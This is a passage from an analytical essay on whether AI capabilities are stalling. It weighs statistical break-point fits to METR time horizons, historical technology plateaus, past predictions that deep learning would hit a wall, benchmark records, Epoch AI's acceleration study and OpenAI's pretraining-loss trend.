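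To allow for this, researchers penalise each extra parameter. Two common scores are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = *n* × ln(RSS / *n*) + 2*p*

BIC = *n* × ln(RSS / *n*) + *p* × ln *n*

The number of data points is *n*, the number of parameters is *p*, and RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the data and the line. Lower AIC and BIC values are better. The bent line has two extra parameters, *c* and *k*. With 15 data points, it must reduce the squared error by 23% to have the lower AIC and by 30% to have the lower BIC. If the date of the break were fixed in advance, noise around a straight line would produce a 23% reduction about 8% of the time and a 30% reduction about 4% of the time. Searching for the best date makes such reductions more likely, so the true rate of false alarms is higher.

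Users of the forum LessWrong have argued about whether METR's time horizons show such a break, in this case towards faster progress. *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations* compared three curves on a logarithmic scale. The bent line had the lowest AIC, with a break in March 2024 for the 50% horizon and in April for the 80% horizon. Another analysis reached a similar result with BIC. One critic replied that the date of a break is often unstable, and suggested refitting the line with some models left out. In repeated fits that each left out a random fifth of the models, the middle half of the break dates fell between late February and early May 2024. About 5% fell at the start of 2023 or earlier.

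A critic also objected that BIC's penalty is arbitrary, and preferred to start with explicit odds, such as 4 to 1 in favour of a straight line, and update them according to how well each line explains the data. Starting from those odds, a BIC advantage of roughly 2.8 for the bent line would make the two lines equally likely. Korenblit later fitted a Bayesian version and also found a break in early 2024. The bent line got 64% of the weight when the two models' predictions were combined, but the models fitted almost equally well, and Korenblit called the result "a lean, not a clear win".

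METR's results show past progress clearly but can't rule out a stall in the next few years. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to the results, including a straight line, an accelerating curve and one that levels off, and all four fitted about equally well. On the straight line, models would reach 50% success on month-long tasks in about September 2028. On the accelerating curve, they would reach it in November 2027, and on the levelling curve, practically never. A METR researcher replied that results going back to 2019 would probably favour the straight line or slight acceleration, but the four curves still fitted about equally well when the earlier models were included.

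Breaks near the end of a series are the most suspect. If only one score follows the break, the bent line can pass exactly through that score, however unusual it is. For example, the break that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's pretraining loss came in February 2026, so they had less than a year of later data.

A single model's score can be very uncertain too. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks lasting between one and four hours, and gives a confidence interval for one model's horizon of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, which is about two years of progress if the horizon doubles every 207 days. One disappointing model is therefore weak evidence of a stall. The trend across many models is more reliable than any single horizon, partly because METR gives the models the same tasks.

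### How often technologies stop improving

The starting odds of a stall can be estimated from how often other technologies have stalled. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) examined 11 series, including the fuel efficiency of tractors, land speed records and the span of the longest bridge, and found at least one plateau in each. The 23 periods of progress lasted 20 years on average, and the 18 plateaus lasted 21. Two of the plateaus, both in the energy of particle accelerators, were marked slowdowns rather than complete stops.

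The plateaus lasted from 5 to 53 years, with a median of 18 years, so a flat year or two in AI would be too short to compare with any of them. There were 18 plateaus in about 460 years of progress, or one for every 26 years. That gives roughly a 4% chance that a plateau begins in any given year of progress, and about a one in three chance over ten years.

These figures are only a rough guide, because AI Impacts did not choose the series at random. It took them from Devendra Sahal's 1981 book, *Patterns of Technological Innovation*, and from its own investigation of sudden jumps in technology. Series with sudden jumps may have more long flat stretches than others. For example, after lasers raised the maximum intensity of artificial light by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, the record did not change for 19 years. Many of the series also plot records, which stay flat until somebody breaks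 them.

AI Impacts picked out the plateaus by eye, without a statistical test. Some plateaus were still going when the data ended, so the average length is probably an underestimate. The technologies may have stopped improving for many reasons, including physical limits, changing costs, regulation and the diversion of research during the Second World War. Engineers may also have found the best version of a basic design and needed a new one. Language models could stall in a similar way if developers ran out of ways to improve the Transformer.

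### Neural networks before 2012

Deep learning had a long stall before AlexNet. Dean recalls in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* that neural networks produced impressive results on toy problems but nothing interesting on real-world ones, and fell out of favour in the 1990s. Many of the ideas already existed. AlexNet used convolution, a technique that lets a network recognise an object wherever it appears in an image, which *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) traces to work by LeCun in 1989, 23 years earlier.

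The networks lacked compute. The millionfold increase over 1990 that Dean thought they needed started to become available around 2008. Better chips were only part of the reason, since growth of 35% a year would have raised the number of transistors on a chip about 220-fold in those 18 years. Researchers also began to train networks on graphics processors, which suited the calculations well. One team reported a nearly 20-fold speed-up in 2004, and another reported up to 73-fold in 2008.

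This was a real stall on real-world tasks, though not on every measure: the record error rate for MNIST's handwritten digits almost halved in the five years after 1998. It also shows why the third step of the test matters, since comparisons at the compute available in 2000 would have suggested that neural networks were a dead end. Nobody could yet test them at the scale where they worked well. The stall lasted about as long as the average plateau in AI Impacts' data and ended when an input became cheap enough.

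An earlier slump may have been caused partly by a forecast of a stall, which can drive researchers and money away if it is widely believed. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest neural networks were severely limited, and doubted that more complex ones would do much better. Enthusiasm then cooled for more than a decade, according to Gary Marcus's 2022 Nautilus essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and the neural network pioneer Frank Rosenblatt lost some of his funding.

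### Past announcements of a stall

In December 2017, Chollet wrote that deep learning had entered "diminishing returns territory" in 2016 and 2017 for most of the problems it had transformed, such as vision and speech. He was right about diminishing returns, but progress continued. In the rebuilt-test study, the best ImageNet model of 2018 mislabelled 17.1% of the original images. By 2020 the leading error rate had fallen to 11.5%, though this took much more compute.

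Marcus quoted Chollet's remark at the start of his 2018 paper and argued that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". The paper listed ten weaknesses, such as the need for huge amounts of data and a limited ability to apply lessons to new situations. In one experiment it described, adding a misleading sentence to passages in a reading test cut the average accuracy of 16 models from 75% to 36%. Results like this reveal the limits of the models of the time, but a single set of results doesn't measure how fast they were improving.

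In a 2022 essay, Marcus warned more directly that developers might already be reaching the limits of scaling, and that the scaling laws were only observations that might stop holding. Larger models had become more fluent, but research at DeepMind and elsewhere suggested that scaling was starting to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Marcus recommended hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbolic rules, and pointed to a 2021 contest in the dungeon game NetHack, where a purely symbolic program had beaten the best deep learning entry by three to one.

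GPT-4 followed a year later, and reasoning models after that. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, Marcus counted one more huge advance since the essay and admitted that he had not anticipated how well a system like OpenAI's Deep Research might work. He still thought his main argument had held up, because scaling alone had not produced general intelligence and models still made things up and reasoned badly. He told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence. That claim is narrower than the essay's title and is compatible with rapid progress.

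Marcus also counted reasoning models as partial support for hybrid systems, because DeepSeek had used fixed rules to check some answers while training its R1 model. Reasoning models do support the view that scaling had to be combined with new techniques. But the rules only scored R1's answers during training, and the finished model is still a neural network, so its success is hardly evidence that deep learning had stalled.

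By November 2026, Marcus had shifted his emphasis to money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), he still maintained that language models were unreliable and followed instructions poorly, and argued that they might not improve fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars invested. He conceded that high company valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. Falling share prices could eventually slow AI by reducing spending on compute, but they do not measure what models can do.

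Also in 2022, a PhD student in machine learning argued online that research had been slowing for about three years. The student attributed that period's impressive results to scaling up methods from 2018 or earlier, chiefly the Transformer. Developers could not repeat a thousandfold increase in model size, the student argued, and nobody was yet willing to spend billions of dollars on training runs. The student expected most future gains in less-studied applications rather than in the areas that had advanced furthest.

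The replies made good objections. They said that three years was too short to judge a trend, and that more useful models might bring in enough revenue to pay for larger ones. They also said that if a few basic advances had produced so much progress, one more might be enough for several more years of it. Reasoning models later bore out the last objection fairly well. The student's forecast about spending held up less well. GPT-6 Astra used several hundred times the training compute of Google's PaLM, one of the largest models when the student wrote, and Marcus cites a report that Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models cost $10 billion to develop. The student's claim that basic ideas were arriving more slowly is harder to judge, because any short list of discoveries is weak evidence.

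Reports that deep learning had hit a wall became much more common in late 2024. Ilya Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI and left to start another company, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The investor Marc Andreessen said that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities", as Marcus recounted in Fortune (2025). *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall* concluded more narrowly from such reports that returns to scaling pretraining were levelling off while OpenAI's o1 offered another way to make progress. It also noted that Sutskever's company had much less money than its rivals and so had an interest in saying that scale mattered less.

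The evidence since then suggests that one kind of progress, the gains from pretraining, slowed temporarily. On Anthropic's capability index, GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had developed as Orion, improved on GPT-4o by less than half as much as o3 did. But pretraining loss has fallen faster since early 2026, and Raschka takes OpenAI's figures as confirmation that pretraining has not plateaued. Developers who looked only at pretraining in 2024 had good reason to worry, but they could not tell from the slowdown alone whether it would last.

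The journalist who wrote about the wall had predicted in June 2024 that the next generation of models would disappoint, partly because he had seen only marginal improvements since GPT-4. After OpenAI announced o3 that December, he wrote in *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* that he had been wrong about those improvements. The top score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. He still thought one way of improving models might be stalling while another took over. His earlier concern about cost remains reasonable, since o1's scores rose linearly only when the compute it used for reasoning grew exponentially.

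Sutskever still argues that scale is not enough, but he has changed his dates for the age of scaling. In 2024 he said it was the 2010s. In a later remark quoted in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling, and said research was now returning. Periods whose dates can shift by most of a decade are too vague to test against performance data.

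In November 2026, Stanford's AI100 study again concluded that scaling was hitting limits, according to Ana Maria Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026). Earlier false alarms are only weak evidence against this warning. If a plateau has about a 4% chance of beginning each year, someone who announces one every year will usually be wrong several times before being right.

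## The record by decade, and the trend since 2022

Records for speech recognition, image recognition, translation and the board game Go begin in or near the mid-2000s. They allow a direct check of Premise 2 of the stall argument, that a decade's change in performance is no larger than noise. The earliest systems in the table used little or no deep learning, so the first decade includes the switch to it.

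| Task and measure | Mid-2000s | About 2016 | Latest comparable result | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone speech, words wrong | about 15% | 5.8% | 5.1% (2017) | about half a point |
| ImageNet photographs, first guess wrong | no test yet | about 19% | 8.9% (2023) | about 0.3 points |
| English to Spanish, human rating from 0 to 6 | 4.89 (older design) | 5.43 | none | about 0.1 |
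| Go, Elo rating | 431 | 3,739 | 5,185 (2017) | depends on the number of games |

In 2004, IBM's best system got about 15% of the words wrong in recorded telephone conversations. Microsoft brought this down to 5.8% in 2016, on a test of 21,400 words spoken by 40 people. The simple standard error formula gives margins of error of half a point or less. The true margins are wider, because one unclear speaker can cause many errors, but the nine-point fall would be much larger than the margins even if they were three times as wide.

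After 2016, the test could show little further improvement. Professional transcribers got 5.9% of the words wrong when Microsoft tested them and 5.1% when IBM did. Microsoft's system reached 5.1% in 2017. Some of the remaining errors are on words that people disagree about.

The ImageNet contest began in 2010, so comparing results with 2006 requires an older test. On Caltech-101, a set of photographs of 101 kinds of object, a leading method from 2006 labelled 64.6% correctly and a deep network from 2014 labelled 93.4%. Each result varied by less than a percentage point when researchers divided the images differently.

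AlexNet's first guess was wrong for 43.5% of ImageNet's test images in 2012. The best model in the rebuilt-test study got 17.1% wrong in 2018, and Google's CoCa got 9.0% wrong in 2022. The error fell by about 14% a year in both periods, although the yearly drop in percentage points shrank from 4.4 to 2.0. The record then improved by only a tenth of a point in 2023. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) that about 6% of the test's labels are wrong, so the best models may have had only about three points left to gain.

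The cleanest comparison for translation is Google's 2016 test of its phrase-based system, a design from the mid-2000s, against its new neural one. Raters scored 500 sentences for each language pair. From English to Spanish, the old system averaged 4.89, the neural one 5.43 and human translators 5.50. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, the gain was more than eight times its standard error. Google had refined the old system for ten years, so a system from 2006 would probably have scored lower. The improvements of 60% to 87% that Constantin noted are shares of the gap between the old system and human translators. From English to Spanish, the neural system closed 0.54 points of a 0.62-point gap, or 87%.

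No later study used the same scale, so the gain since 2016 is harder to measure. At the 2024 WMT machine translation contest, human judges ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model, first in most of the 11 language pairs. The organisers nevertheless titled their report *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*.

GNU Go won the full-board Go event at the 2006 Computer Olympiad. DeepMind later gave a slightly newer version an Elo rating of 431, and gave the AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 a rating of 3,739. The four-to-one win over Lee is weak evidence by itself that AlphaGo was stronger, since a player equal to him would do at least that well 19% of the time. But in 2017 AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat the version that played Lee 100 games to 0. With 95% confidence, AlphaGo Zero's chance of winning a game was above 97%, which means a lead of at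 least 600 points.

Ratings like these don't capture every weakness. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a Go program that was far stronger than any human in ordinary play. He used a trick that another program had discovered.

Premise 2 is false for all four tasks in the first decade. In the second decade, image recognition and Go again improved by much more than noise, but no test shows how much speech and translation improved. Results from the telephone test alone would suggest that progress ended in 2017.

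Harder tests show continued progress since then. In March 2025, METR reported that leading models completed fewer than 10% of tasks that took people more than about four hours. Less than a year later, it estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 would succeed half the time on tasks that take people about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, had given a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, and Opus 4.6 reached half that by February. The essay warns against treating the 12-hour estimate as exact, because METR has few very long tasks and often had to guess how long people would need for them. But even if the true figure were only four hours, the success rate at that length would have risen from roughly 10% to 50%.

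### Epoch AI's search for an acceleration

The April 2026 study by Epoch AI asked whether progress had sped up. It used four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code

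On the logarithmic scale, a straight line means horizons double at regular intervals, and an upward bend means those intervals are getting shorter.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure:

| Curve | What it implies about progress |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant rate |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A jump, a new rate or both when reasoning models arrived |
| A straight line with at most one bend | The rate may change once, at a date chosen by the fit |
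| A line with a logarithmic term | The rate keeps rising, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | The rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | The rate rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | The rate rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | Scores become infinite at a finite date |

A flexible curve can always fit past data closely, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the scores of the earliest models, predicted the scores of later models, then added one more result to the data and repeated the process. The first forecasts started in January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML.

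To check that the ranking of curves didn't depend on one lucky forecast, Epoch AI dropped each result in turn, or each tenth of the data for daily series, and looked at whether a different curve won. It also prepared the data in four ways. The usual way counts only models that set a new record. Another counts only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two convert the records into daily values, with or without smoothing the steps between them. Without smoothing, a company that splits one improvement into several releases can seem to be progressing faster. The main conclusions were the same each time.

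Progress on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics was clearly faster than a single straight line from 2023 onwards would predict. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the other accelerating curves also forecast well, so the study cannot determine exactly how fast progress has become or whether it is still accelerating.

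WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line forecast its results best, suggesting steady progress without acceleration. This may be because the test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in recent reinforcement learning. The short run of earlier results could also have hidden a real change of pace.

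The three measures that accelerated are not fully independent, because the ECI includes some of the same mathematics benchmarks. All three concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, which makes reinforcement learning easier. Progress on tasks such as writing or giving advice may not have sped up. The study also cannot isolate a cause, because reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and more computation per answer all arrived within a few months of each other. These are good reasons to doubt that AI has accelerated on all kinds of tasks, but none of the four measures shows any sign of a stall.

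The gains are also much larger than the uncertainty in individual scores. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 126 in March 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 121 to 130, and Claude Fable 5 a score of 162 in June 2026, with an interval of 159 to 166. But the gap between one record and the next can be smaller than the uncertainty. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro's record by less than a point, and their intervals overlap almost completely.

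### METR's faster doubling time

METR revised its time horizons in early 2026, using new tasks and newer models. According to the newsletter *AGI Progress Journal*, the revised doubling time as of February was 183 days for all models and 123 days for those released since 2023.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, 2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| Revised, all models | 183 days | 4-fold |
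| Revised, models since 2023 | 123 days | 7.9-fold |

The interval for the last figure is 100 to 149 days, or about 13-fold to 5.5-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January revision, puts the 2024 and 2025 trend at a doubling every 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. METR had mentioned that possibility in its first report, when the evidence for it came from only six models.

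Fits to shorter periods show even faster growth but are less reliable. The newsletter's own fit to the most recent six months gave a doubling time of 45.5 days, which would lengthen horizons about 260-fold in a year. A few models with unusually high estimates can produce a slope that steep.

Errors in the human completion times do not seem to explain the trend. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact, although some tasks had few attempts and others had no successful ones. When ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move them by a factor of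 2.3 in either direction. A factor of 2.3 is a little over one doubling, so such an error would shift the date at which models reached a given horizon by about five months without changing the slope. The slope could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

The scale may have exaggerated the acceleration, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. A small improvement could therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, whereas raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger improvement.

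The best models crossed that easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, about when the trend seemed to speed up. Some of the acceleration dated to 2024 could therefore be an artefact. But Fithian found the relationship close to linear outside this range, so the easy stretch cannot explain the growth from about an hour in early 2025 to about 12 hours a year later.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) disagree more fundamentally, arguing that METR's data do not support exponential growth at all. They fitted an S-shaped curve and found that its inflection point, after which gains shrink, had already passed. They also proposed a model in which basic abilities and reasoning improve at separate rates, and proved that it leads to an inflection in the near future. However, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was estimated to be larger, in minutes, than all the earlier progress combined, which should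 not have happened if gains had been shrinking. That estimate is loose, and a levelling curve fits METR's results about as well as several others do, so their forecast could still turn out right, but it does not describe a slowdown that had already happened.

Measuring the next steps will be harder. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), supplements time horizons with a METR Capability Index (MCI), which combines results in a similar way to Epoch AI's index.

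### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

The largest acceleration in any recent series is in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the loss, which meet at the date that best fits the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit.

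A fall of 0.022 in loss raises the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of code by about 2%, and a fall of 0.156 raises it by 17%. In the nine months after the break, loss fell as much as it would have in more than five years at the earlier rate.

Progress was less even than the earlier rate suggests. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, roughly as much as the first line implies for the whole period up to 2026. The loss of OpenAI's main models then hardly changed for almost three years. The ratio of seven therefore depends on how one fits the line, and METR later gave a range of four to ten.

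The curve's shape could also be partly an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Toby Ord has this concern and that OpenAI acknowledges it had little held-out code to test on. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog, doubts that an artefact explains the result. A small test set would make the curve's level uncertain, but the models share much of that error because they all predicted the same code. The small test set is a bigger problem if the code happened to resemble what newer models had learned from.

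The evidence also leaves out compute. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

*gw's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) attributed the break to two years of delayed work arriving at once. By gw's account, OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining during those two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. Once OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems, it could apply all those improvements and use the computing capacity that had built up. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have been enough for another large training run, since outside estimates put the longest runs at three to four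 months. gw thinks more exciting explanations have to beat this simple one, and that METR should have discussed it.

OpenAI released Spud as GPT-5.5 in April 2026. At the launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, called the previous two years "surprisingly slow", according to the newsletter post *I would say, like, I think the last two years have been* (2026). His remark fits the idea of a backlog.

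GPT-5.5 accounts for little of the fall, though. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that its loss is close to that of GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. Most of the improvement beyond GPT-4.5 came in the models after GPT-5.5. This fits gw's account if those were the models in which OpenAI combined the new methods with much more compute, but it would be harder to explain if GPT-5.5 had already used up the backlog.

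Loss fell from about 0.91 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 0.76 with the later model that produced OpenAI's new mathematical results. If that took about three and a half years, loss fell by an average of 0.04 a year, twice the earlier rate and a quarter of the recent one. If gw is right about a backlog, the curve should soon flatten towards roughly that average rate. If methods or AI assistance have lastingly sped up pretraining, loss should keep falling at close to 0.156 a year. The series is still too short to distinguish between these explanations.

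Anthropic's figures somewhat support the backlog explanation. When Kaplan published the company's loss curve on 4 December 2026, METR added a comparison to its earlier post. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, summarises the comparison. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was relatively flat, and a company without a long pause would have less catching up to do. The two companies measured loss on different data, so the levels and slopes of their curves are not directly comparable.

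### Why the capability indexes did not bend

Techkoll reports no break at that time in either the ECI or METR's own index, although one would expect models' capabilities to grow faster if pretraining suddenly improved several times as fast. The ECI's record rose by 14.8 points a year between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and by 15.0 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Those dates are a weak test, because OpenAI's largest falls in loss came with later models.

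On 5 December, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation in a research note. Loss measures only how well a model predicts each piece of text. Models also differ in how well they use a long output to solve a problem, for example by trying an approach, checking it and starting again. The ECI and the MCI let models write as much as they need, so both abilities raise the score.

The main source of OpenAI's progress may have shifted from better use of long answers to lower loss. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year. In 2025, 13 of those points might have come from better use of long answers and two from lower loss. In 2026, the split might have been seven and eight. The index would then rise in a straight line even though loss fell much faster in the second year.

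This accounts well for the earlier years, when o3 scored far above GPT-4o with almost the same loss. For 2026, it also requires that progress in using long answers slowed by about as much as progress in pretraining sped up. That is possible, particularly if developers moved people and computing from reinforcement learning to pretraining, but measuring each part directly would be more convincing. METR presents the note as a possible explanation that has had less review than its research reports and does not necessarily reflect the whole organisation's view.

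The indexes could also be missing some of the gain. Benchmark developers react to the models they test, and *dprkay's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) suggests that this may bias capability indexes towards straight lines. The indexes also consist of tasks with known answers, so they leave out solutions to open problems, which include some of the most striking recent results. On 5 December, Techkoll reported OpenAI's announcement that one of its models had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, a famous open problem in geometry.

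### OpenAI and Anthropic sped up at different times

The ECI record has risen steadily, but companies have improved at different rates. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running thread that now includes a reply to METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, separates the record by developer. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 and soon held nearly all the records, so the field's acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Although each company sped up once, the record did not speed up a second time, as it would have if Anthropic's acceleration had added to OpenAI's.

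Epoch AI's scores for Anthropic's models bear this out:

| Period | First and last model | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to June 2024 | Claude 2 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 points |
| June 2024 to September 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 points |
| September 2025 to June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 | 22 points |

The last figure depends heavily on Claude Fable 5. If the period ends instead with Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier, the gain is 16 points a year and the acceleration is much smaller.

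METR had better data when it assessed Anthropic's rate of progress in November 2026, because it used internal figures. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that most of the METR staff involved thought Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's published assessment left out most of the evidence but included a graph of scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI, which shows recent models' scores rising by about 29 points a year.

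People who accept the doubling disagree about its cause. Some think Anthropic's own coding agents now speed up its research. nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did, and got the same benefit later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because agents were not good enough then. Since the two accelerations look alike, nostalgebraist sees no need for a different cause the second time. The similarity is some evidence for this explanation, but the data are sparse, and two different causes could easily produce accelerations of similar size.

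dprkay redrew METR's graph to see which other patterns would fit. METR had rejected the idea that Anthropic's progress consisted only of a single jump when it introduced its larger Mythos models. A jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fitted quite well, however, and allowing ten weeks for the new models to affect research gave 1.69 times. For the smaller Opus models alone, the slope was about 35 points a year. That cannot last alongside a slope of 27 to 29 for Mythos, because the smaller models would overtake the larger ones. dprkay suspects that Anthropic is using the larger models to train the smaller, which would let the latter catch up for a while.

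METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. A third favoured an explanation that the published version redacts, describing it only as a factor other than AI. dprkay estimates an acceleration of about 1.5 times for much of 2026 and about 2 times more recently, but the error bars are large enough that the whole pattern could be noise around a single steep line.

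### Success on real work

All these figures come from tests, which Naam argues are a misleading guide to what AI can do at work. Naam's evidence is data that OpenAI and Google published in the autumn of 2026 about how their own staff use AI. A benchmark-based estimate gives the best model in September a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

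Those ratios compare each company's models with the best model from any company. The lower ratios of 33 and 41 come from matching each company's figure with the benchmark estimate for the same model. The original AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of rapid AI progress, gave ratios of 111 and 114. Naam's finding of slow growth on real work at OpenAI covers June to October.

Naam's explanation is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work because a computer has to be able to mark them right or wrong. METR's own research supports this. In a March 2026 study listed in its *Notes*, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests.

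But benchmark scores can overstate the amount of useful work without overstating how fast it grows. If maintainers reject half of the successful changes every year, doubling the benchmark score still doubles the number of useful changes. Showing that real progress is slower requires measurements of real work at several dates, and June to October is a short period.

Naam lists three objections from critics: the ECI may be a poor basis for estimating time horizons, Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible. The first objection is serious because Naam derived the 26.7 hours by converting ECI scores into horizons, not from a METR measurement, and the conversion becomes less reliable as horizons outgrow METR's tasks. The second helps explain why comparing different companies' models gives a ratio of 133, but not why the ratio is still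 33 for the same model.

Impossible tasks could account for much of that remaining gap. Suppose the 80% horizon on possible tasks is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as METR's results suggest, and that 15% of the tasks people give an agent are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the agent must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. On METR's curve, it can do that only for tasks a twenty-fifth as long as its 50% horizon. The measured 80% horizon therefore shrinks by a factor of five, while the 50% horizon falls by only about a third. A fivefold reduction would lower Naam's ratio from 33 to about seven, which is still a large gap.

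Faults in the data also distort results most at high success rates, so lower rates are worth examining. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the source of Naam's OpenAI data, estimates that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If success falls with task length as steeply as on METR's tests, this implies that the horizon grew about 3.4-fold in seven months, doubling roughly every four months, which is about as fast as METR's revised trend.

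Naam may therefore be right that agents are still far from dependable on real work, even though their success on longer tasks is rising quickly. The comparison between March and October is also imperfect, because researchers decide which tasks to hand over. It overstates the agents' improvement if researchers learned to choose suitable tasks, and understates it if they began handing over harder ones.

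## What a stall, or its absence, would mean for the pace of AI capabilities

According to the stall argument, AI capabilities will grow slowly because each discovery now yields less. How much growth would slow depends on how fast compute grows, how often discoveries come and how much each one adds.

### Compute, discoveries and yield

Suppose compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, and researchers make *n* discoveries a year that each multiply efficiency by *m*. Effective compute then grows each year by a factor of

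*g* × *m*ⁿ

Capability indexes rise roughly in line with the logarithm of effective compute, so the pace of progress on such an index is proportional to

log *g* + *n* × log *m*

The formula adds the contributions of compute and discoveries, so a fall in one slows progress without stopping it. The first row of the table uses the recent 4.3-fold yearly growth in training compute and a 2.8-fold yearly gain in efficiency. Four discoveries a year is only an example. In the last two rows, compute grows 1.35-fold a year, as it might if budgets stopped growing. This is the long-run growth rate for transistors on a chip.

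| Case | Growth in compute | Discoveries a year | Gain from each | Growth in effective compute | Pace compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent rates continue | 4.3-fold | 4 | 29% | 12-fold | 100% |
| Discoveries come half as often | 4.3-fold | 2 | 29% | 7.2-fold | 79% |
| Discoveries yield much less | 4.3-fold | 4 | 5% | 5.2-fold | 66% |
| Budgets stop growing | 1.35-fold | 4 | 29% | 3.8-fold | 53% |
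| Budgets stop growing and discoveries yield much less | 1.35-fold | 4 | 5% | 1.6-fold | 20% |

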